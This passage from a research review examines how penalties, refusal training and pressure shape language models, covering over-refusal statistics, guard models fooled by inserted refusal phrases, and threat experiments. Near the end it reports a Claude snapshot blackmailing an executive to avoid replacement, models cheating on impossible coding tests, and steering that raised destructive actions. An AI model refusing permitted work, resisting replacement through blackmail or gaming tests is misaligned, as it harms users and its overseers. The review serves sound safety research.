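where β sets the strength of the charge. Suppose β is 1 and an attempt makes two extra calls. If 12 of 16 attempts are right, a right answer earns 0.35 points instead of 1. If only 2 of 16 are right, it earns 0.89. A wrong answer earns nothing with or without tools, so avoiding a tool never pays if the model needs it to get the answer right. At least 2 of the 16 attempts also have to do without tools, which shows whether the model needs them.

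Their closest test of this warning is a comparison of different values of β. A moderate penalty improved accuracy and a very strong one reduced it. Results were similar at all penalty strengths for roughly the first 25 steps, but this is weak evidence about the effect of early penalties, because the method automatically weakens the penalty while the model is still failing most questions.

With Qwen2.5-7B, the method beat GRPO by 7% on average over nine question sets and made 18% fewer tool calls. The penalty mattered most for questions that required searching. Without it, calls on one such set rose from 1.99 to 3.49 per question, and accuracy fell from 54.1 to 51.2.

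The new method's better-targeted reward reduced unnecessary searching, but the model still called tools on easy maths problems. On GSM8K, the original model got 90.2% of the problems right without any tools. After training with the new method, it got 92.0% right but made 1.01 calls per problem, only slightly fewer than the 1.08 it made after GRPO. It made almost the same number, 1.00, on the far harder problems of AIME 2024.

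### Penalising repetition

A penalty can also target rigid behaviour itself. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (Dupty, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does household tasks. Agents trained with reinforcement learning sometimes repeated an impossible action until they ran out of steps, or went back and forth between the fridge and the microwave.

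Dupty and colleagues kept the reward for completing the task and subtracted a fixed amount whenever the game repeated a text from earlier in the same attempt. If the game returns 30 texts in an attempt and 12 of them are distinct, the agent receives 18 penalties. If every impossible action produces the same error message, the agent is penalised for each one after the first, even if the actions differ. This should discourage impossible actions in general as well as exact repeats.

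The penalty favours variety in the situations an agent reaches, which is different from variety in its choice of actions. If an agent has seen four different texts once each, the entropy of what it has seen is 2 bits. A new fifth text raises this to 2.32 bits, while a repeat of one of the four lowers it to 1.92. If an agent chose at random among impossible actions, its policy would have high entropy, but it would keep seeing the same error message.

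Dupty and colleagues report higher success rates than recent methods on ALFWorld and on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and fewer impossible and repeated actions. The penalty directly discourages some of this repetition, so the higher success rates are better evidence that the agents became more flexible. The penalty could still hinder tasks that require returning to a place where nothing has changed.

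Penalising steps that reveal nothing new seems to break Li and Shi's rule against penalising a lack of progress. It needn't lead to inaction, because an agent that does nothing in ALFWorld keeps getting the same text, so the penalty continues. In tasks that an agent can end early, though, such a penalty could make quitting the best choice, just as a penalty on every step can.

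## Refusal training, red-teaming and what models learn to refuse

Training on red-team attacks can make a model refuse requests it should grant, much as penalties for wrong answers can make it say "I don't know" to questions it can answer. Both replies are nearly always safe. The causes differ, though, because refusal training usually works by imitation, without penalties. Over-refusal is also closer to Easterbrook's idea than saying "I don't know" is. For example, a model that refuses to explain how to kill a frozen computer program because of the word "kill" has responded to one cue and ignored the rest of the sentence.

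### How red-team prompts become training data

Once red-teaming has found requests that get harmful help from a model, developers pair each one with a refusal and mix these pairs with ordinary requests and helpful answers. They then fine-tune the model on the mixture, which means training it further to make the chosen replies more likely. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity that training minimises as

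α × (loss on refusals) + (1 − α) × (loss on helpful answers),

where the loss on a reply is smaller the more probable the model makes it. With α = 1, the model learns only from refusals. With α = 0.2, each helpful answer counts four times as much as each refusal.

A small number of refusals in the training data is enough to change a model's behavior. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 harmful prompts paired with refusals. The two larger models then responded safely to more than 90% of harmful prompts, but the refusal rate for harmless prompts that sounded harmful also rose above 20%.

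### The wording that remains

Xue and colleagues give the example of a request for help with a fake testimonial video, in which actors pose as real customers. Only the deception makes the request harmful, but the training example pairs all of it, including "create a video" and "can you help me", with a refusal. A model could learn to refuse because of any of these phrases.

To test this, they had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training prompt to remove only the harmful intent. They kept the rewrites that GPT-4o answered and call them refusal triggers. A version of Llama 3 modified to refuse very little turned down 4% of these triggers before training and 71% after training with α = 0.2.

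GPT-4o then reworded the triggers to resemble the originals less and less. The trained model refused 45% of the loosest versions, which dropped several details of the original request. It had refused 2% of them before training, so training caused nearly all of these refusals. In a similar test on Llama 2, refusals fell from 67% for the triggers to 32% for the loosest versions. That decline is harder to interpret because the untrained model's refusals also fell, from 22% to 3%. With α = 1, the Llama 3 model refused at least 96% of every version, so it had learned to refuse almost anything.

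The evidence from the model's internal states is weaker. Xue and colleagues compared a trained Llama 2 model's states for everyday requests with its states for the triggers, and found that the requests it refused were closer to the triggers than the ones it answered. However, they measured these states in the later layers at the last token of the prompt, just before the reply begins, and the model refused 95% of the triggers. The states may therefore have been similar because the model was about to refuse in both cases, whatever the wording. The rewording experiment doesn't have this problem, since it changed the prompts and counted the refusals.

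### How refusals spread to similar prompts

Lu and colleagues studied how refusals spread through a model's shared weights. As with the shopping agent's attempts, training a model to refuse one prompt makes it more likely to refuse another, roughly in proportion to how similar the two prompts' gradients are. They looked only at the first token of the reply, which earlier work had found largely determines whether a model refuses.

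As a simplified example with made-up numbers, suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability σ(*v*), where σ is the function used earlier for the chance of answering. The score *v* starts at −4 for every prompt. Refusal training raises it by 8 for harmful prompts and, for any other prompt, by 8 times that prompt's similarity to the harmful ones.

| Prompt | Similarity | Refusals before | Refusals after |
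|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1 | 2% | 98% |
| Harmless but alarming | 0.7 | 2% | 83% |
| Ordinary | 0.2 | 2% | 8% |

In real training, the helpful answers in the mixture would counteract some of this. Using 25 prompts of each kind, Lu and colleagues found that the similarity between the harmful prompts and the harmless but alarming ones was high and fairly stable throughout training. They also tracked the probability that their smallest model would refuse one ordinary question, about how hurricanes form. It reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training, although the model's overall ability and the quality of its replies hardly changed.

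The spread depends on whether the network already represents the two kinds of prompt differently, not on how the refusals are taught. Rewarding refusals or penalising harmful answers would also change shared weights.

### Teaching the difference

If harmless words become linked with refusal, training the model to answer prompts that contain those words should break the link. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 helpful examples from Alpaca, a public collection of ordinary instructions, with 248 helpful examples made from the refusal triggers.

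They also compared imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a fixed rule scored the model's replies. The table gives results for Llama 3. OR-Bench is a collection of harmless prompts that sound harmful, and this test used its hardest ones.

| Measure | Before training | Imitation, Alpaca | Imitation, triggers | Reward, Alpaca | Reward, triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% | 7% | 4% |
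| Maths problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| OR-Bench prompts refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% | 98% | 57% |
| Harmful requests answered | 86% | 1% | 8% | 8% | 25% |

The triggers greatly reduced over-refusal with about one-ninetieth as many examples. But the model still refused far more OR-Bench prompts than before training, and answered more harmful requests than the model trained with Alpaca. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below the original level, but their results for imitation contradict this.

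Matching the harmless examples closely to the harmful ones seems to matter a great deal. With examples made from the loosely reworded triggers instead, the model refused 55% to 60% of everyday requests, about as many as with Alpaca.

The reward columns are more relevant to whether penalties and rewards make a model inflexible. With the same Alpaca data, the model trained by reward still answered maths problems and nearly all everyday requests, while the one trained by imitation refused most of both. Reward training was no better at avoiding over-refusal on the hardest OR-Bench prompts. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reward, because the reward training also penalised the model for moving away from its original behaviour. All the figures come from searching replies for typical refusal phrases, which can miss unusual refusals and count helpful replies that include an apology as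 refusals.

Lu and colleagues tried to separate the two kinds of prompt by adding a training stage before refusal training. They used 250 harmless prompts from XSTest, a hand-written test of harmless requests with alarming words, and 500 harmful prompts. The added stage pushed the two groups apart in a middle layer of the network and pulled the members of each group together. In the made-up example, cutting the similarity from 0.7 to 0.3 would lower refusals of the harmless prompts from 83% to 17%.

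For comparison, they also added the XSTest prompts directly to ordinary refusal training. The table shows how many OR-Bench prompts each model refused.

| Model | Refusal training | With XSTest prompts added | After the contrast stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28% | 31% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66% | 47% | 29% |
| Llama-3-8B | 41% | 41% | 15% |

The models remained about as safe as before, and the smallest became safer. Adding the XSTest prompts directly helped only one model. This fits Xue and colleagues' finding about matching, since the XSTest prompts weren't made from the harmful prompts in the training data. The contrast stage used the same harmless prompts and worked better. That supports the explanation based on similarity, although the contrast stage also used 500 extra harmful prompts. After the contrast stage, Llama's accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 45%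 to 39%, and another model, acting as a judge, preferred its replies to the ordinary version's only 46% of the time.

### Formulaic refusals and reasons

The replies in the training data matter as well as the prompts. A typical refusal starts with a stock apology and then explains why the request is harmful. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, separated these two parts. They fine-tuned models with no earlier instruction training on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the replies to the harmful requests. The table shows how many harmless XSTest prompts and harmful MaliciousInstruct requests two of the models then answered.

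| Reply used in training | Harmless answered, Llama | Harmless answered, Mistral | Harmful answered, Llama | Harmful answered, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Reason only | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| Reason in general terms | 66% | 69% | 2% | 3% |
| Reason naming the request | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

Removing the stock refusal nearly doubled the number of harmless prompts that Llama answered. Reasons that named the requested action helped further, perhaps because the model had to use the content of the request to produce them. Harmful answers also rose slightly. On four tests with prompts designed to get around refusals, models trained only on reasons did about as well as models trained on refusals with reasons.

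Wording that doesn't refuse can cause the same problem. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" before every reason, Llama answered only 44% of the harmless prompts, close to the 39% it answered with the stock refusal at the beginning. It answered 55% when they used fifteen different refusals instead of one, and 60% when they moved the stock refusal to the end.

These results suggest that a fixed opening works like a label for harmful requests. It appears only in replies to those requests, so the model has to predict it from the prompt alone, and any word common in harmful requests helps with that prediction. The model then continues with a refusal because that is what followed the opening in training. Kim and Kim also found that when training included the stock refusal, the first token was more predictable after both harmful prompts and harmless but alarming ones. That would be expected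 of a model that had learned a fixed opening, so it isn't independent evidence that the opening causes over-refusal.

They then measured which words in a prompt the models relied on. For 79 harmless XSTest prompts, they judged by hand whether the most important words were meaningful, meaningless or merely risky-sounding. For the model trained on reasons alone, the important words were meaningful in 78 prompts. For the model trained with stock refusals, they were meaningful in seven, meaningless in 24 and risky-sounding in 48. This is the closest result on language models so far to Easterbrook's narrowing of cues, but the judgements were subjective and the model's training involved no threat or penalty.

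In a further experiment, Kim and Kim trained five models, each of which saw the stock refusal only on harmful requests containing a different word, such as "drug" or "shoot" (about 51 of the 256 harmful requests). Each model answered fewer harmless prompts containing its own word than the model trained on reasons alone. For "shoot", the figure fell from 88% to 72%, while the other four models still answered 88% or 90% of those prompts. The result for "money" is less clear. The targeted model answered 36% of the harmless prompts about money, compared with 60% for the reasons-only model, but the other four models also answered only 42%. With 50 prompts per word, the targeted model answered only three fewer than the other four did.

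### Models that screen replies

A similar shortcut appears in guard models, which check prompts and replies for harmful content. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) examined two datasets for training them. In one, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts were labelled harmless. In the other, only 114 of 19,750 refusals were labelled harmful. A guard can therefore do well in training by treating refusal language as a sign of safety, without checking what else the reply contains.

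Feng and colleagues tested nine guards on harmful replies to which they had added a refusal phrase, leaving the harmful content unchanged. In one test, a guard trained on the first dataset changed its verdict from harmful to harmless for 38% of the replies with at least one of three such phrases. Unrelated sentences had this effect on fewer than 1%. Two guards trained on data with more varied safe replies changed their verdicts about 5% of the time, hardly more than with unrelated sentences.

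These guard models learned from labelled examples, so penalties and adversarial pressure don't explain the shortcut. The shortcut also matters when a developer uses such a guard to score another model's replies during training, because penalising a visible sign of misbehaviour can remove the sign without stopping the misbehaviour.

The shortcut can be partly undone without retraining. Feng and colleagues found a small set of components that contributed to it in each of seven guards. When they suppressed these components, the average share of verdicts that changed fell from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards still recognised genuine refusals almost as well as before, so they had kept the information needed to tell a real refusal from a phrase that only sounded like one.

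### Disturbing a model's activations

Red-teaming with text is slow, because someone has to find each prompt that makes the model fail. Latent adversarial training (LAT) disturbs the model's activations instead, which are the numbers that its layers compute from the prompt. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, describe the method in two steps. If *f*(*x*) is the activation for prompt *x*, an adversary looks for a disturbance δ, no larger than a set size ε, that most increases the loss on the desired reply. The model then trains to give that reply from *f*(*x*) + δ. In short, training looks for weights that minimise

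max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(*f*(*x*) + δ, *y*),

where *y* is the desired reply, usually a refusal.

Merzouk and colleagues use an ℓ2 limit, which didn't make attributions sparser in image classifiers. But that result came from changing the input, so it is weak evidence about which words a language model uses after latent adversarial training (LAT).

LAT makes models much harder to misuse, but it can also make them less useful. Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*, reported these scores before and after LAT:

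| Test | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 46% | 44% | 63% | 61% |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 24% | 8% | 75% | 46% |
| Ordinary requests | 78% | 13% | 99% | 92% |

Knowledge scores hardly changed, but scores for solving problems and handling ordinary requests fell sharply, especially in Llama 2. This may be because the models kept most of what they knew but often failed to produce a useful reply.

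Tests of ability can also miss the damage. Merzouk and colleagues stopped LAT on Qwen3-8B before its scores on maths, knowledge and factual accuracy declined, but by then the model refused 99% of the hardest OR-Bench prompts, up from 53% before LAT.

Both papers propose a rival to LAT and share several authors, so independent researchers should check these figures. *Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes another rival method, reports a smaller effect. It compares five forms of LAT, including its own, on three models. Refusals of OR-Bench prompts rose from 6% to 12–22% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 10% to 20–38% for Llama 3, and from 1% to 3–5% for Mistral. The models' average scores on three tests of reasoning, maths and factual accuracy fell by less than six points in every case.

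These results don't necessarily conflict with the 99% figure. Chen and colleagues' training data included 1,000 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, different from those in the test, so the models had been trained to answer that kind of prompt. The version of LAT that Merzouk and colleagues tested used about 165,000 ordinary examples to preserve ability. Like the Alpaca examples in Xue and colleagues' experiments, these apparently did little to stop models refusing harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

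It is also unclear how much of the over-refusal comes from the adversary. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, ordinary refusal training without an adversary produced refusal rates of 98% or more on the same hard prompts. To isolate the adversary's effect, researchers would need to train the same model on the same prompts with and without disturbances, then compare how often it refuses harmless requests. Chen and colleagues trained a version without disturbances, but used it to compare resistance to attack.

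That comparison does support the idea that adversaries should be varied. Chen and colleagues argue that most forms of LAT keep exposing a model to the same kind of failure, much as KataGo's attackers all exploited rings. Their method searches for disturbances that produce different kinds of harmful replies. Training on the 64 most varied disturbances made the model as resistant as training on all 512, and much more resistant than training on one. Their method also caused the least over-refusal on Qwen and Llama, but three of the four other methods caused less on Mistral.

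### Training on general traits

Another proposed remedy involves no harmful prompts. Merzouk and colleagues used LAT to train a model to disagree with 66 short statements adapted from personality questionnaires, such as "I insult people", while an adversary disturbed its activations. They hope that a model trained to reject bad traits in general will refuse harmful requests without linking refusal to particular topics.

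On Qwen3-8B, this reduced harmful replies to nearly zero and barely changed scores on standard tests. The model refused 66% of the hardest OR-Bench prompts, 13 points more than before training but far fewer than the 99% after standard LAT. Merzouk and colleagues conclude that a general increase in refusals can't account for all the improvement in safety. That seems right, though the 13-point rise may account for some of the improvement.

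The earlier version of the method did much worse. Le and colleagues trained a model on 45 desirable traits and 21 undesirable ones, and it still refused 97.3% of the same harmless prompts, compared with 99.6% after LAT. A model that refuses that many harmless prompts can barely distinguish them from harmful ones, though Le and colleagues present the result as better calibration. They didn't report the refusal rate before training, and the two papers used different models, so the improvement in the later paper may not come from the change in method.

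Merzouk and colleagues also tried statements with wrong or randomly assigned answers. These too could eventually make harmful replies rare, but the models lost much of their general ability. A low rate of harmful replies is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned to recognise harm, because a model that has stopped working properly also gives few harmful replies.

### Lasting effects and released models

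Researchers ran these tests soon after training, so the results don't show whether over-refusal, or a remedy for it, would survive later fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of a reply, and a change concentrated there might be easy to undo. Xue and colleagues tested a method meant to make refusals less superficial by training the model to refuse even after it has begun to comply. With Alpaca as the harmless data, Llama 2 went from refusing 5% of the hardest OR-Bench prompts to almost all of them, so making refusals less superficial doesn't solve the problem of recognising what to refuse.

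Released models already refused at very different rates before this extra training. Qwen3-8B refused 53% of the hardest OR-Bench prompts. In Chen and colleagues' tests on OR-Bench, Llama 3 refused 10% and Mistral 1%, but Mistral was also much easier to misuse. These rates can't show what causes over-refusal, because the models differ in their design, their data and the mix of imitation, rewards and red-team prompts in their training.

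A model can over-refuse without any change to its weights. In *When LLM Defenses Backfire*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested eleven defences that operate while a model is in use, such as filters and added instructions. With one that makes the model examine a request before answering, Gemma-2-9B accepted none of the unsafe XSTest prompts, down from 11%, but it fully refused more than half of the safe ones. A high refusal rate in a finished product may therefore come from such defences as well as from the model's training.

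## Finished models put under threat or pressure

Researchers can threaten a finished model, tell it that mistakes will have serious consequences, or give it a task it can't complete, all without changing its weights. These tests can show whether the model acts out a threat response, but not whether penalties or adversaries in training caused it, because they don't compare models trained in different ways. A model could also learn such a response from human writing, which contains many descriptions of people who panic when frightened or cheat when cornered.

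### Threats and tips

Google co-founder Sergey Brin has claimed that models tend to do better under threat. *I’ll pay you or I’ll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini, using 198 graduate-level science questions from the GPQA Diamond benchmark and 100 engineering questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Each model answered every question 25 times under each of nine prompts. One prompt added nothing to the question. Some threatened to punch the model, report it to HR, shut it down or kick a puppy, and others offered it a tip of a thousand or a trillion dollars.

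The threats and tips had no meaningful effect on average. Of the 40 comparisons with the plain prompt on each benchmark, 5 were statistically significant on GPQA and 10 on MMLU-Pro, while chance alone would produce about two on each. The largest gain, nearly 10 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, came when Gemini 2.0 Flash was given a story about paying for a mother's cancer treatment. That prompt promised a billion dollars and mentioned that the model's predecessor had been killed, so it mixed a reward with a threat.

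The shutdown threat was written as an email, and both Gemini models scored much lower on MMLU-Pro because they responded to the email instead of answering the question. Laycock considers such distraction a weakness of many experiments on threatened people too.

Results on individual questions varied much more, with gains of up to 36 points and losses of up to 35. Meincke and colleagues found no way to predict which prompt would help with which question. Some of these swings are probably due to chance. If a model gets a question right half the time, two sets of 25 attempts with the same prompt will differ by at least 36 points about once in 65 comparisons. The GPQA test alone involved 7,920 comparisons.

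These results are good evidence that an idle threat doesn't make a model much better or worse at exam questions. They are weaker evidence about narrowing, since a model could use less of the information in a question and still pick the right option. All five models also date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

### Penalties stated in the prompt

Unlike a threat to punch a model, a stated penalty for mistakes gives it a reason to abstain when it is unsure. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) told 11 frontier models that a right answer would earn 1 point, abstaining would earn 0, and a wrong answer would lose between 1 and 100. At a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% likely to be right. The models almost never abstained at any penalty, whether the questions were grade-school maths, medical exam questions or GPQA. The revised version of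 October 2026 reports the same finding.

In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found much the same in models including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. They also asked each model how confident it was. On a very hard exam, GPT-5 nano reported an average confidence of 51% at penalties of 10 or more, where it should have answered only if its confidence was above 91%. Its decisions matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Every model scored better when the researchers applied the threshold themselves, using the confidence the model reported.

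The models' accuracy and reported confidence hardly changed as the stated penalty rose, so these measures showed no sign that the penalties disrupted the models' thinking.

Other studies have found that models respond somewhat to stated stakes. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, cites tests by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models declined more questions as the required confidence rose. But when the required confidence was 75% or 90%, all four scored worse than if they had declined every question.

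The wording may explain the difference, because Kalai and colleagues' prompt gave credit for abstaining, while the prompts that produced almost no abstention gave none. *I-CALM* (2026) reports a test of this kind on GPT-5 mini. The model got 42% of its answers wrong when a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1 and abstaining earned 0.4. Raising the penalty to 100 left this share at about 43%. Raising the reward for abstaining to 40 lowered it to 29%, although the model would then have scored best by never answering.

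Moon found an even stronger effect of wording in 12 versions of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. When the required confidence was 75%, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. With that instruction, raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% changed the abstention rate by less than one percentage point.

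Misjudging their own knowledge was only part of the small models' problem. Moon also told them the probability that a proposed answer was right, so they only had to compare two numbers. They still averaged just 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the requirement and 1 means following it exactly.

A model is inflexible if it behaves the same whatever the penalty for a mistake, but threat isn't the cause, because it behaves that way even when the penalty is small. Mohamadi and colleagues blame training that rewards any answer over no answer, which would make this a habit learned from ordinary reward. But they also have evidence that penalties affect abstention more in training than in prompts. When they trained a separate model for each penalty, abstention rates on maths problems varied by 34 percentage points across the models. A single model trained with varying penalties stated in its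 prompts changed its abstention rate by only 8 points.

### Scarcity in a survival game

In *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents*, Pasichnyk (2026) put pressure on agents by making food scarce. Sixteen agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, lived on a small grid, where they could gather food and tokens, move, attack, trade, rest or train. Each agent used up a fixed amount of food per turn, called upkeep, and died when its food ran out. The prompt described the agent's situation but gave no advice on strategy.

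Six of the 22 runs differed only in upkeep. Agents completed the most trades, 29, at an upkeep of 5. They completed 11 and 12 in the two runs at the lowest upkeep and 8 at the highest. Pasichnyk interprets this as a Yerkes-Dodson curve, in which moderate pressure increases cooperation and extreme pressure destroys it. The table gives one run at each level, with trades per 100 actions calculated from the published totals.

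| Upkeep | Turns | Total actions | Trades completed | Trades per 100 actions | Share of actions that were trade offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60 | 648 | 11 | 1.7 | 2.8% |
| 4 | 60 | 537 | 12 | 2.2 | 3.9% |
| 5 | 60 | 419 | 29 | 6.9 | 8.4% |
| 6 | 58 | 308 | 16 | 5.2 | 6.5% |
| 7 | 20 | 201 | 8 | 4.0 | 9.5% |

Much of the fall in trades at high upkeep happened because agents died early and had less time to trade. Between an upkeep of 5 and 7, total trades fell by more than 70%, but trades per action fell by only about 40%. The agents under the most pressure also offered trades most often. Only about 42% of their offers succeeded, compared with about 82% at an upkeep of 5, perhaps because starving agents had little to exchange. Agents with plenty of food have little need to trade, so trading could peak at medium scarcity even if pressure doesn't affect how agents make decisions.

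The peak may be due to chance, because it comes from a single run and results varied widely in an earlier version of the simulation. Three runs of that version, with an upkeep of 2 and the same number of food and token sites, produced 37, 4 and 0 trades. The two runs at an upkeep of 2 in the main comparison agreed closely, but they used the same random seed, so they may understate how much results vary.

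The agents' actions became more varied as upkeep rose, with entropy increasing from 0.76 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1. Pasichnyk dismisses this as an effect of the small number of actions in short games, but small samples tend to lower measured entropy, and with 201 actions of six kinds the error is only about 0.007. A better objection is that the game at an upkeep of 7 lasted 20 turns, so the comparison is between the early part of one game and 60 turns of another. Comparing the first 20 turns of every game would remove this problem.

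The claim that behaviour shrank to movement alone comes from other runs, which had an upkeep of 8 to 15 and lasted 5 to 12 turns. Movement made up only 56% to 68% of actions in these runs. The most extreme run had no trades according to the text, but one trade and four attacks according to the full results. These runs also had only two or three places to gather anything, compared with 13 in the main comparison, so agents had to walk further to find food.

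The analogy with Yerkes and Dodson's mice is loose because the mice were learning, while these agents had fixed weights and started each game afresh. Trading also isn't the same as performing well. In the main comparison, the number of survivors fell from three or four at the lowest upkeep to one at the highest, so survival didn't peak in the middle.

### Steering towards desperation or calm

Changing a model's internal state is a more direct way to test for a threat response. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) did this in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. For each of 171 emotion words, such as "desperate" and "calm", the model wrote 1,200 short stories about characters feeling that emotion. The researchers then fed the stories back into the model and averaged its activations from the 50th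 token onwards, where the emotion should be clear.

If *a*ₑ is the average activation for emotion *e* and *ā* is the average over all 171 emotions, the emotion vector is

*v*ₑ = *a*ₑ − *ā*.

They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text, to reduce the influence of anything unrelated to emotion. To steer the model, they added a multiple of a vector to its activations while it ran, leaving its weights unchanged.

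The vectors respond to more than emotional words. In prompts where a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, the "afraid" vector became more active as the stated dose rose to dangerous levels, although only the number changed.

Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), describes two tests of misconduct. In one, the model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned from emails that another system was about to replace it and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Without steering, it blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Steering towards desperation raised the rate and steering towards calm lowered it. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) give the extremes as 72% and 0% in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* The blackmail test used an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude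 Sonnet 4.5, and Anthropic reports that the released model rarely blackmails anyone.

The other experiment used coding tasks with requirements that no honest solution could meet. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt and subsided once a cheating solution passed the tests. Steering the model towards desperation increased cheating, and steering it towards calm reduced it. Steering away from calm also increased cheating and produced outbursts in capital letters. When the model was steered towards desperation, however, its reasoning sometimes stayed composed while it cheated.

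Smaller follow-ups suggest that the effect isn't specific to Claude. *Steering blackmail through a model's emotional state* reports that steering Gemma 3 12B between desperation and calm could raise or lower blackmail. *Emotion and authorization steering both move cheat* reports that emotion steering moved the cheating rate between 4% and 44% in the much smaller Gemma 2 2B. Each covers only one model.

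These experiments are good evidence that emotion-related activity can change what a model does, but they measured misconduct, not how many cues the model used. Cheating may even require flexibility. An impossible coding task resembles a maze with a blocked path, and a model that exploits a loophole in the tests has found an unusual way round. Steering towards anger produced the closest thing to impaired judgement. Moderate steering increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

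Goldenberg and Gross argue that the model's emotion vectors don't narrow its attention, because the structure of its computation is the same whatever the vectors do. They offer no measurements, and the argument isn't conclusive, because even with a fixed structure, how much a model draws on each earlier word depends on its activations, which steering changes. Researchers could test for narrowing by comparing attributions with and without steering.

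It is also uncertain whether the vectors represent emotions. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) suggests that they may instead track situations that people describe in emotional language. The "desperate" vector would then reflect something like having few options left. On this view, steering towards desperation makes the model act as if it were cornered, which in its training text usually leads to cheating.

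Peiris points to Anthropic's tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which steering with vectors for positive emotions increased destructive actions and steering with vectors for negative emotions reduced them. Anthropic attributed this to negative emotions making the model stop and think. Steering towards perfectionism, a personality trait, had the same effect. Threat rigidity would predict a quicker return to habit under negative emotion, so the finding counts against a simple version of the analogy.

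Sofroniew and colleagues state that their results don't imply that the model has subjective experience. They also found that the vectors mostly reflect the emotion relevant to the upcoming text, which may be a fictional character's, and don't carry a lasting mood.

### An experiment that would connect pressure to training

Anthropic reports that the emotion vectors come mainly from pretraining on human text, while later training changes how active they are. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, later training made "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. This hints that training can affect how a model responds to pressure, but the later training included many methods, so penalties may not have contributed to these changes.

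To isolate the effect of penalties in training, researchers would have to train identical copies of one model with either rewards or matched penalties, then give them all the same pressure tests. Mohamadi and colleagues come close by training models with different penalties, but changing the size of the penalty also changes when a model should answer, so a model that abstains more isn't necessarily less flexible.

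Zhu and colleagues' success-only and failure-only schemes would be a better match, since they differ only by a constant. Researchers should again train without subtracting the average reward. They should also compare the copies at equal accuracy and train several of each kind, because single runs can differ widely.

Each copy would then do the same tasks with and without pressure, such as a shutdown threat, a high stated penalty or a shrinking limit on steps. The tasks should measure breadth directly, for example by hiding a useful clue in an unexpected part of the prompt or disabling the tool that the model normally uses. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that pressure lowers the reward-trained copies' success from 70% to 66% and the penalty-trained copies' from 70% to 58%. The penalty-trained copies' extra loss of 8 percentage points would be evidence that training with penalties had made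 them more vulnerable to pressure. If they instead did worse than the reward-trained copies by the same amount with and without pressure, the penalties would have narrowed them in general, without creating a threat response.
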